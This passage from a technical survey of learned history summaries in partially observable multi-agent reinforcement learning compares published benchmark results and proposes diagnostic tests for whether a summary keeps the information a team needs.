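The tiger scores show that agents lost much of the reward even with a complete record of what they had done and heard. By its last decision in a five-step game, an agent has taken four actions and heard four sounds, all of which fit in a four-step window. The team with this window still earned only 2.02, while the planner earned 7.02, so the agents must have failed to learn the best use of the record.

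The three-step box-pushing game also suggests that the recurrent network is limited by training rather than capacity. Ten numbers are more than enough to encode three steps, yet the recurrent team scored 12.63, even lower than the team using principal components. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that recurrent networks are hard to train, because the training signal tends to shrink or blow up as it passes back through many steps. A window avoids this problem because its contents are fixed and only the Q-network needs training.

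The window also gave the Q-network a larger input. If each past sound and action in the tiger problem is encoded with one number per possible value, four steps take up 4 × (2 + 3) = 20 numbers, compared with ten for the recurrent summary. The test therefore compares the two designs at different input sizes.

### How competitive the scores were

Mao and colleagues describe their results as competitive with many end-to-end approaches, which train one network to turn raw data into decisions. The table includes only one competing learning method, oSARSA, and the recurrent summary beat it in one of 15 comparisons, the six-step tiger game, by 2.50 to 2.34. In the longest games, the recurrent team earned 74% of the planner's reward on the grid, 68% in box pushing and 9% in the tiger problem.

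The 9% figure understates the tiger result. Agents that listened at every step would score −14 over seven steps, while the planner scored 9.99. The recurrent team covered about 62% of the distance between those scores, the window 66% and principal components 61%, so the choice of summary made little difference.

It is fair to call the recurrent agents competitive with oSARSA on the grid and, at most game lengths, on box pushing, given that oSARSA trains centrally and the recurrent agents only share network weights. The label overstates their results on the tiger problem. The most important result for history summaries is that a plain window did better in 10 of the 15 comparisons. The scores date from 2020, and Sinha and colleagues' direct search, which has access to the model, later reached 13.76 in a ten-step tiger game with a few memory states per agent.

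Principal components came last in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Mao and colleagues attribute this to the method keeping the directions with the most variance, which need not be the most useful for prediction. Fitting the components to random histories probably made this worse, because it spreads the variance evenly. With random histories, the best four components account for less than a fifth of the variance in a ten-step tiger history written as zeros and ones. In box pushing, the team with principal components scored about 34 whether the game lasted five, six or seven steps, while the planner's score rose from 108 to 156.

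The scores do not test the paper's limit on the gap between value functions, because the errors of the three summaries are unknown. Testing it would require a comparison in which the errors change and little else does.

### Prediction with one agent

Subramanian and colleagues tested their prediction-trained summary on three classes of single-agent problems. They compared it with an LSTM agent that had no prediction loss and was trained with *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard method that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

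- **Small problems**, with about ten hidden states or fewer. These were the one-agent tiger problem, a maze with a piece of cheese in it, and a voicemail system that must work out whether a caller wants to save or delete a message. Asking costs 1, a correct choice earns 5, and deleting a message that the caller wanted to save costs 20.
- **Medium problems**, with hundreds or thousands of hidden states. In one, a rover pays to sample rocks that may be worthless, guided by a noisy long-range sensor. In the other, a drone must cross a 5×5 grid without meeting an agent on the ground, which it sees only when that agent is nearby.
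- **Large problems**, consisting of 11 grid worlds from a collection called MiniGrid. The agent sees a 7×7 patch in front of it, cannot see through walls, and earns a reward only when it reaches the goal. The reward shrinks with the time taken.

Each experiment used 10 random seeds for the small and medium problems and five for the grid worlds.

| Problem | Prediction-trained agent | PPO agent |
|---|---|---|
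| Tiger, voicemail, cheese maze | Close to the planner or better | Close to the planner or better |
| Drone | Close to the planner | Close to the planner |
| Rover | Close to the planner | Stuck at a worse policy |
| Simple Crossing: find gaps in walls (4 worlds) | Learned | Learned |
| Lava Crossing: the same, with lava for walls (2 worlds) | Failed | Learned |
| Key Corridor: fetch a key and open a door, smallest version | Learned | Learned |
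| Key Corridor, two larger versions | Learned | Failed |
| Obstructed Maze: the key is in a box (2 worlds) | Learned | Failed |

In the cheese maze, both learning agents beat every planner that Subramanian and colleagues tried, so those planners had not found the best plan.

The prediction-trained agent did best on tasks where it had to do several things in the right order before getting any reward, which fits Ni and colleagues' results on grid worlds. It failed in both versions of Lava Crossing, where exploring is much harder because a single wrong step ends the game.

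However, the two agents differed in more than their losses. The PPO agent also learned a value function and used it to train the policy, while the prediction-trained agent learned from total rewards alone. One agent was scored on separate test games and the other on recent training games. So these results show that the whole method works, but not how much of the gain is due to prediction.

### Changing little but the loss

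Seyedsalehi, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2023) made a cleaner comparison in *Approximate information state based convergence analysis of recurrent Q-learning*. They modified R2D2, a strong recurrent form of Q-learning that stores stretches of past play and learns from them repeatedly. R2D2 normally trains its recurrent network on errors in the estimated values. The modified version trains that network on errors in predicting the reward and the next observation, and uses the value errors to train only the Q-network.

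The first part of the paper examines whether this kind of learning converges. The usual proof for Q-learning requires that the agent's current state determine the probabilities of the next one, and a learned summary generally lacks this property. The proof by Seyedsalehi and colleagues instead tracks the hidden state, observation, summary and action together, because these four do determine the probabilities of their next values. If the agent explores so that every combination keeps coming up, the estimates converge to the exact solution of a smaller problem, whose rewards and probabilities are averages over the histories that share a summary.

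Those averages depend on how the agent explored, so two agents that use the same summary but explore differently can end up with different policies. The limit on the loss from following the learned policy improves on the earlier one for endless games because ε and δ are now averages over time, with less weight on later steps, instead of the largest error at any step. The proof assumes a finite number of summaries and an update rule that stays fixed during learning. In the experiments, the summary was a list of continuous numbers and its update rule kept changing, so the guarantee does not strictly cover them.

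The experiments used 22 MiniGrid tasks, five random seeds and four million steps of play. The table gives average scores for nine tasks, and a score near 1 means the agent reached the goal quickly. The last two columns show results with *prioritized replay*, in which the agent replays stored experiences more often when its value estimates for them were badly wrong.

| Task | Trained on prediction | Trained on values | Prediction, prioritized | Values, prioritized |
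|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Crossing, 9×9, one wall | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Lava Crossing, 9×9, two columns of lava | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Lava Crossing, 11×11, five columns | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| Door and key, 8×8 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Key Corridor, four rooms | 0.78 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Key Corridor, six rooms | 0.08 | 0 | 0.62 | 0 |
| Obstructed Maze, open box | 0.93 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
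| Obstructed Maze, closed box | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Four rooms in a row | 0.28 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Without prioritized replay, the agent trained on values scored higher than the agent trained on prediction on 13 of the 22 tasks, mostly by small margins on easy ones. It scored zero on seven harder tasks, while the agent trained on prediction scored above zero on six of them, though only 0.08 on one.

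Part of this advantage came from the way the agents replayed their experience. With prioritized replay, the agent trained on values solved the 8×8 door-and-key task slightly better than the agent trained on prediction, and made some progress on three more of the seven tasks. It still scored zero on the other three, where the agent trained on prediction scored between 0.62 and 0.90. Prioritized replay also lowered the scores of the agent trained on prediction on many easy tasks.

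The prediction-trained agent received observations that a separate network had already compressed, while the rival received raw observations. Because this could have affected the scores, Seyedsalehi and colleagues also ran the rival with the same compressed observations. Without prioritized replay, it scored zero on the same seven tasks, so the compression does not explain the gap.

The prediction-trained Q-learner scored 0.88 and 0.92 in the two Lava Crossing worlds where the 2022 agent had failed. Both agents learned their summaries from the same kind of loss, so the 2022 agent probably failed because of how it learned its policy. It used each game once and discarded it, while a Q-learner can replay a rare successful crossing many times.

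Seyedsalehi and colleagues also tracked prediction loss and reward during training on eight tasks. Rewards barely changed until the loss fell to about 0.5, then began to climb. Almost anything that improves with training would show a similar pattern, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of the two agents. But the proposed mechanism makes sense, because as predictions improve, histories with the same consequences get similar summaries, so a reward earned after one history teaches the agent about all of them.

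Varying λ, the weight that balances reward prediction against observation prediction in the loss, made little difference on the four tasks where it was tested. Only λ = 0.999, which nearly removes observation prediction from the loss, did slightly worse. This is consistent with tasks where the reward is zero at every step except the last, since predicting it does very little to train the summary.

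### Are the limits tight?

Better prediction tends to raise rewards, but the formulas for lost reward may still not give useful numbers. A poor score could come from a bad summary, a badly trained network or a poor search for a policy, and most experiments don't separate these causes. Yang, Zhang and colleagues ruled out the last two in *Discrete Approximate Information States in Partially Observable Environments* by using problems small enough to solve exactly. Yang's 2023 thesis of the same title also presents this work.

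Yang and colleagues' main case was the cheese maze. It has 11 cells but only seven different observations, so an agent often cannot tell where it is. Movement and observations involve no chance, and only 15 beliefs can arise. The researchers fixed the number of values the summary could take and used an optimization program to sort the 15 beliefs into those values with the lowest possible combined error in predicting the reward and the next summary. They then computed the best policy for the resulting small model.

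| Values in the summary | Result |
|---|---|
| 15 | Reward and prediction errors are both zero |
| 11 | Errors are above zero, but the value function is exactly right; the limit on its error is 17.6 |
| 9 | The smallest summary from this program that still gives the best policy |
| 7 | The limit on the error of the value function is 189.9, orders of magnitude above the true error |

At 11 values, the formula gives an error limit of 17.6, but the actual error is zero. The limits are also unreliable for ranking summaries. When Yang and colleagues added a loss for predicting observations, some of the resulting summaries had larger errors by the theory's measure but gave more accurate value functions. The extra loss helped most when the summary was too small to keep all the relevant information.

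The nine-value summary is easy to interpret. The program merged three beliefs: certainly in the bottom left cell, certainly in the bottom right cell, and an even chance of either. The agent should go north in all three cases, so it doesn't need to tell them apart.

The agent needs fewer than nine values. Yang and colleagues worked out by hand a controller with seven memory states that follows the best policy. It is not a good approximate information state, because the theory requires accurate predictions after every action and the controller predicts badly after actions the best policy never takes. They then gave less weight to errors in predicting what follows beliefs that share the same best action, and the program found an eight-value summary that also recovered the best policy. Meeting the theory's conditions therefore guarantees good decisions, but an agent can make good decisions without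 meeting them. The capped counter in the tiger problem was another example of this.

A second experiment used a robot in a corridor with a continuous range of positions. Yang and colleagues grouped similar beliefs into clusters and solved the resulting small model exactly. They compared this with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, that received the full belief as input. Although the full belief has no error, the agents using it earned less reward and their results varied more between runs. Finding a good policy on a continuous belief was harder than finding the best policy on a rough version of it. Prediction error is therefore only one part of the loss, and a designer may do better to accept some of it if that makes the policy easier to compute.

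Using more clusters lowered the prediction error sharply but raised the reward only modestly. In the third test, a simulated robot used small greyscale images to push a pile of carrot pieces into a target area. The robot could push the pile into a circle, an H or a T using a summary that did not have to predict images.

### Prediction in teams

Subramanian and colleagues, Seyedsalehi and colleagues, and Ni and colleagues measured gains from prediction losses only in problems with one agent. The finding that the limits are loose in practice also comes from single-agent problems. Subramanian and colleagues extend their theory to the coordinator of a team but do not test that extension. The gains may not carry over in full to teams, because an agent in a team is partly predicting teammates who are still learning.

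More recent work on teams does train summaries to predict. The 2025 paper *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* comes closest to literally learning an embedding first and a policy second. Each agent's model first learns to infer the environment's hidden state from that agent's own history. Each agent then learns its own value function using the inferred state, without any central training. The argument for separating the stages is that hidden states are a better training target than rewards.

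The first stage needs the true states, which are usually available only in a simulator. A belief about the state is also an incomplete target for a team, because it leaves out what the teammates have observed.

In *MA-JEPA* (2026), the agents instead learn to predict compressed observations. Each agent has a network that summarizes its own past, and it acts on that summary alone. During training only, a joint predictor uses all the agents' summaries and actions to predict each agent's next compressed observation, and a central network helps the policies learn. Kao and Subramanian described a similar scheme in 2021 but did not test it. The joint predictor plays the role of their all-seeing supervisor.

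The design also partly addresses that scheme's weakness in the coin game, where the supervisor could rely on one agent's summary alone. In *MA-JEPA*, each agent must also use only its own history to predict the part of its summary that its next observation will determine. An agent's next observation depends partly on its teammates' actions, so this loss gives it some incentive to keep evidence about them.

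Reward is an imprecise measure of such summaries because it depends on many things besides a team's memory. According to *One Future, Every Robot* (2026), researchers have usually judged predictive systems for teams by their reward, the quality of the futures they imagine, or the communication that emerges. That paper instead has every robot in a swarm predict the same future quantity, a description of the whole swarm that does not depend on the number of robots, and scores the predictions for accuracy and for agreement between robots.

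Agreement matters because accurate agents can still choose conflicting actions, as the two tiger agents sometimes do even under the best plan. *One Future, Every Robot* takes both measurements before any robot uses its predictions to act. They therefore test the summaries directly, but they don't show how much reward better agreement would bring.

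## Step seven: check the summary and the test

A team can score well on a task that doesn't require a good summary. In box pushing, agents with no memory scored almost as high as agents with four memory states. A designer therefore has to check the benchmark as well as the summary.

### Do standard benchmarks need memory?

In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) studied 37 scenarios that researchers commonly use to test teams. In each one, they trained teams with recurrent networks and teams with *reactive* networks, which read only the current observation, using 10 random seeds. They then applied six diagnostics to the trained policies. Five of these use *mutual information*, written I(X; Y | Z), which is how much learning X reduces uncertainty about Y when Z is already known. Each of the five is expressed as a fraction, from 0 to 1,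 of the uncertainty that could be removed.

- **Memory–reactive gap:** the recurrent team's score minus the reactive team's, for runs with the same seed and algorithm. It counts only if a statistical test on the paired differences gives p < 0.05.
- **History–action relevance:** I(history; action | current observation), or how much an agent's past reveals about its action beyond what it sees now.
- **Observation–action relevance:** I(current observation; action).
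- **Private information flow:** I(one agent's history and observation; a teammate's action | the teammate's own history and observation).
- **Action–action coupling:** I(one agent's action; a teammate's action at the same step | both current observations).
- **Directed action information:** I(one agent's past; a teammate's action | the teammate's own past), averaged over the steps of the game.

For example, in the best three-step plan for the two-agent tiger problem, each agent opens a door at the last step if the two sounds it has heard agree. The latest sound removes 48% of the uncertainty about the agent's action, and the earlier sound removes the rest. Observation–action relevance is therefore 0.48 at that step, and history–action relevance is 1.

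A scenario passes the memory test if the gap is significant and the recurrent team's history–action relevance is higher than when the actions are shuffled. For each of the last three diagnostics, a scenario passes if any agent, under any training method, scores above the shuffled baseline.

| Suite | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
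|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE: simple moving agents that signal or cover landmarks | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX: StarCraft-style battles, older maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| SMAX, newer maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax: one robot body, several controllers | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi: a card game in which players see only the others' cards | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Overcooked, version 1: cooking together | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
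| Overcooked, version 2: the same with hidden information | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 37 | 16 | 26 | 24 | 30 |

Memory helped in 16 of the 37 scenarios, or 43%. In some others it hurt. The recurrent team typically scored 220 points lower in one Overcooked kitchen and 1,028 points lower with a simulated ant. A high score on most of these tasks is therefore little evidence that a team's summary is good.

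### How far to trust the diagnostics

The mutual-information results are weaker evidence than the scores. An agent that acts alone chooses its action from its own history and observation, so given both, a teammate's record adds no information about that action. The exact private information flow is therefore zero for any decentralized team, yet 26 scenarios passed. History–action relevance must also be zero for a reactive policy, but on one StarCraft-style map the estimate was 0.07 for a reactive team and 0.05 for a recurrent one.

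This probably happens because the estimator cannot fully account for what an agent already knows when that knowledge is a long list of numbers. Some of the agent's own information then looks like a teammate's, because their records overlap. Shuffling the actions does not correct for this, because it also breaks the link between an action and the agent's own history. Private information flow may still be a rough sign that hidden information matters to several agents at once. It appeared in one in five Overcooked kitchens before the designers added hidden information, and in nine in 11 afterwards.

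The memory–reactive gap is limited too, because it only shows whether memory helped these particular learners. Tessera and colleagues acknowledge that stronger algorithms might give different results. Version 1 of Overcooked is fully observable, so memory can't help there. Version 2 and Hanabi hide information, but the recurrent teams may have failed to learn to use their memory. At p < 0.05, about two of the 37 scenarios would pass by chance even if memory never helped.

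A recurrent network can also outperform a memoryless one for reasons unrelated to memory. Tao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains*, trained single agents to control simulated robots. On two of the robots, recurrent agents that saw only positions beat memoryless agents that saw the full state. Recovering the missing information cannot explain their advantage. Wider networks and more parallel copies of the environment also raised scores.

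They recommend keeping such settings fixed and changing only how much the agent is told. A task is *memory-improvable* if the better-informed agent scores higher. In Battleship, one agent might see only whether its last shot hit, a second all its past hits and misses, and a third the ships themselves. A perfect memory should raise the first agent to the level of the second. The third agent's score is an upper limit that memory often cannot reach, because past shots do not reveal where the remaining ships are.

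### Conventions in place of beliefs

Agents can also score well as a team without learning anything about their teammates' information. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a *Prediction Game*. Each of four agents sees the last actions of its two neighbours, then chooses an action and predicts what every other agent is about to do. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions, so the game seems to require a good model of the other agents.

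Agents that learned together did almost perfectly, but so did "blind" agents, which received no observations. The agents had settled on fixed patterns of actions, which are easy to predict. The researchers then replaced two of the four agents with ones that follow a set cycle. Each of these starts at a random point in the cycle and repeats an action for a few steps before moving on to the next.

| Agents | Score with the partners they trained with | Score with two replaced |
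|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Reactive | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Reactive, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

Scores fell by about half for all four kinds of agent. When the researchers trained new agents with the cycling partners from the start, the recurrent agents learned to work out each partner's place in its cycle and did well. Reactive agents did worse, and blind agents failed. The recurrent network can therefore learn to use history when a task requires it.

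Agents can legitimately rely on a convention. Under the theory's conditions, a blank summary loses nothing in the original game, just as it lost nothing when two agents could agree beforehand to press the left button. But we can't tell from a score earned this way whether the network could summarize a history that mattered.

The paper also looked at existing benchmarks. Reactive agents matched recurrent ones in Hanabi and beat them in MaBrax, where even blind agents made real progress on some robots. Recurrent agents won by a wide margin on a newer StarCraft-style map, so that map is a better place to test a summary.

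### Measure the errors on new episodes

The papers that prove bounds on lost reward do not give a procedure for checking a team's trained summary, but their conditions imply one with five steps. Published tests cover parts of it.

The designer first estimates the reward and prediction errors on episodes that were not used in training. To do this, the designer freezes the summary and trains two sets of predictors on some of these episodes to predict the reward and the next observations. One set takes all the agents' summaries as input, and the other takes a much longer stretch of their histories. The episodes need some random actions, because the conditions also cover actions that the policy avoids.

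The designer then compares the two sets on the remaining episodes. Random noise raises both losses equally, so the difference between them estimates what the summary lost. Suppose a tiger agent keeps only the last sound it heard. After two rounds of listening, the best prediction of the third sound has an average cross-entropy of 0.568 when made from this summary and 0.518 when made from both sounds. The summary accounts for only the difference of 0.050.

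*Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, 2026) uses a similar comparison to test whether an agent needs memory. One model predicts the next observation from the current observation and action, and a second uses earlier observations to predict the first model's error. The score is the fraction of that error that the earlier observations remove. A designer could test a summary by using it in place of the current observation.

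Mysore hid the velocities in a task where an agent balances a pole on a cart. The score was 0.42 on data from a trained policy but only 0.002 on data from a random one, so the choice of test episodes matters a lot. A memoryless agent earned 43 on this task, while an agent that also saw the two previous observations earned the maximum of 500.

A low score does not prove that memory is unnecessary. Mysore also added noise that carried over from one step to the next, which makes history more useful. The score should have risen as this carry-over grew stronger, but it fell in 8 of 16 combinations of task and algorithm. The first model was flexible enough to fit the pattern in the noise, which left nothing for the second model to find. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) provides a formal statistical test that can flag hidden information, but *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement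 Learning* (2025) explains that such tests become much harder when the summary is a long list of numbers.

### Compare histories that share a summary

An average can hide a few serious errors, so the second step is to look for them directly. The designer collects all the moments with nearly the same summary, splits them by an earlier event, and compares what came next. "Nearly the same" has to be relative to the usual distance between summaries, because the units of an embedding are arbitrary.

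For the agent that keeps its last sound, the designer could take the cases where that sound came from the left and split them into two groups by the sound before it. The next sound comes from the left 82.9% of the time in one group and 50% in the other, so the prediction error is at least half this gap. About 33 cases in each group are enough to make the gap three times its standard error. A gap of 0.05 near even odds would need about 1,800 cases in each group.

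Restarting a simulator from a saved hidden state is not enough, because a history is usually consistent with several hidden states.

The comparison has to run for more than one step. In the corridor with the red or blue light, both histories lead to the same blank walls until the agent reaches the buttons. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example, a version of Connect-4 with seven columns and 1,000 rows. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

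The researchers also trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan. Nearly all the predicted turns were legal, but the street map the networks implicitly learned was badly wrong, and their routes failed when the researchers added detours. They propose testing pairs of sequences. Two sequences that lead to the same place should allow the same continuations, and two that lead to different places should differ in the continuations that are legal from only one of those places.

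*Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) gives a test that needs only the values a learner already estimates. The test compares two estimates of a summary's value. One averages the total rewards that followed the summary, and the other adds the next reward to the estimated value of the next summary. The two agree if the summary is enough to predict rewards and the next summary.

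Suppose the corridor agent remembers nothing and always presses the red button, which earns a reward of 1 if the light was red. After a red light, the actual total is always 1. The second method gives 0.5, because the next summary is a blank wall, and blank walls lead to a reward half the time. The difference shows that the agent's summary doesn't retain the light's color.

The test can miss some problems. For example, if the agent sees two coloured lights and the right button depends on whether they match, each light on its own has an average value of zero, so the two estimates agree. Allen and colleagues found that adding a small random memory usually exposes the problem.

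### Predict the teammates' summaries

The third step applies only to teams. For each agent, the designer trains one model to predict the teammates' summaries from the agent's own summary, and another to predict them from its full history. Both models also take the common information as input. If the second model does better, the agent's summary has discarded information about its teammates.

The first two steps can miss this loss if they use all the agents' summaries together, as in the coin game. The third step would catch it there, because the first agent's discarded reading predicts its partner's summary better than the first agent's own blank summary does.

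### Repeat after the policies change

An agent's predictions depend on its teammates' policies, so the fourth step is to repeat the measurements whenever those policies change. The designer should first measure the errors with the old predictors, then retrain the predictors with the summary frozen. If retraining removes the error, only the predictors were out of date; otherwise, the summary merges histories that now need to be separate.

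In the tiger problem, this happens to the count of lefts minus rights when the partner starts opening doors. The old predicted probability of another sound from the left was 0.745 after both "left, right, left" and "left, left, right". The correct probabilities are now 0.562 and 0.526, respectively. Retraining the predictor would remove most of the error, but no prediction from the count can fit both histories.

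The designer should also try partners that the team did not train with, as in the Prediction Game. A lower score does not necessarily mean the summary is at fault, since the policy may never have learned how to respond to such partners.

### Compare with a longer history

The last step is to train a policy that takes a longer history as input, with the same network width, training budget and number of parallel environments. If it gets a higher reward, either the summary or the training that produced it has reduced the team's reward.

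If the policy trained on the full record earns no more than the one trained on the summary, the result is harder to interpret, because a long record is difficult to learn from, as Mao and colleagues found with their agents on the tiger problem. On small problems, the designer can resolve this by comparing both policies with an exact planner.

### Failures and their signs

| Failure | Sign | Easily confused with |
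|---|---|---|
| The summary merges histories that should be separate | Cases with nearly the same summary have different futures | Chance differences in a small sample |
| An agent has dropped what it knew about its teammates | Its full history predicts their summaries better than its own summary does | Teammates that have changed since training |
| The summary fits an old policy | The errors jump when a policy changes, and retraining the predictors does not remove them | Out-of-date predictors, which retraining does fix |
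| The summary predicts irrelevant detail | The observation error keeps falling, but the reward error and the score do not improve | Rewards that are too rare to show progress yet |
| The benchmark does not need memory | Reactive or blind agents score as well as agents with memory | Recurrent agents that failed to train |

To check for irrelevant detail more directly, the designer can remove a suspect feature, such as the pictures on the television in the robot's room, from the summary's training targets and train again. If the score stays the same or rises, the feature was wasting space in the summary.

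### What sampled errors show about a worst-case limit

Tests on sampled histories give only a lower bound on the worst-case error. One pair of histories with the same summary and clearly different futures proves that ε or δ is not small. If the tests find no such pair, ε or δ could still be large, because the sample may have missed the histories with the largest errors. An agent with 20 million possible histories at its tenth decision, like the one in the earlier count, would meet at most 0.5% of them in 100,000 test games.

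Sampling supports a weaker claim about the policy that produced the games. Suppose the designer can recognize every history on which the summary makes a serious error, and finds none in 1,000 ten-step games. Then, with 95% confidence, fewer than 0.3% of games under that policy contain such a history. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, these errors can shift the estimate of the policy's average total reward by at most 0.03.

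Passing such a test does not limit how much better another policy might do. The tiger agent with the capped counter, for example, would pass and still lose reward by never listening for a third sound. Random actions in the test games help, but they rarely produce long sequences of unusual actions. Liu and Zhang's average-error limits do not solve the problem either, because they require small errors under every policy the agents could have followed, and a test covers only the few the designer ran.
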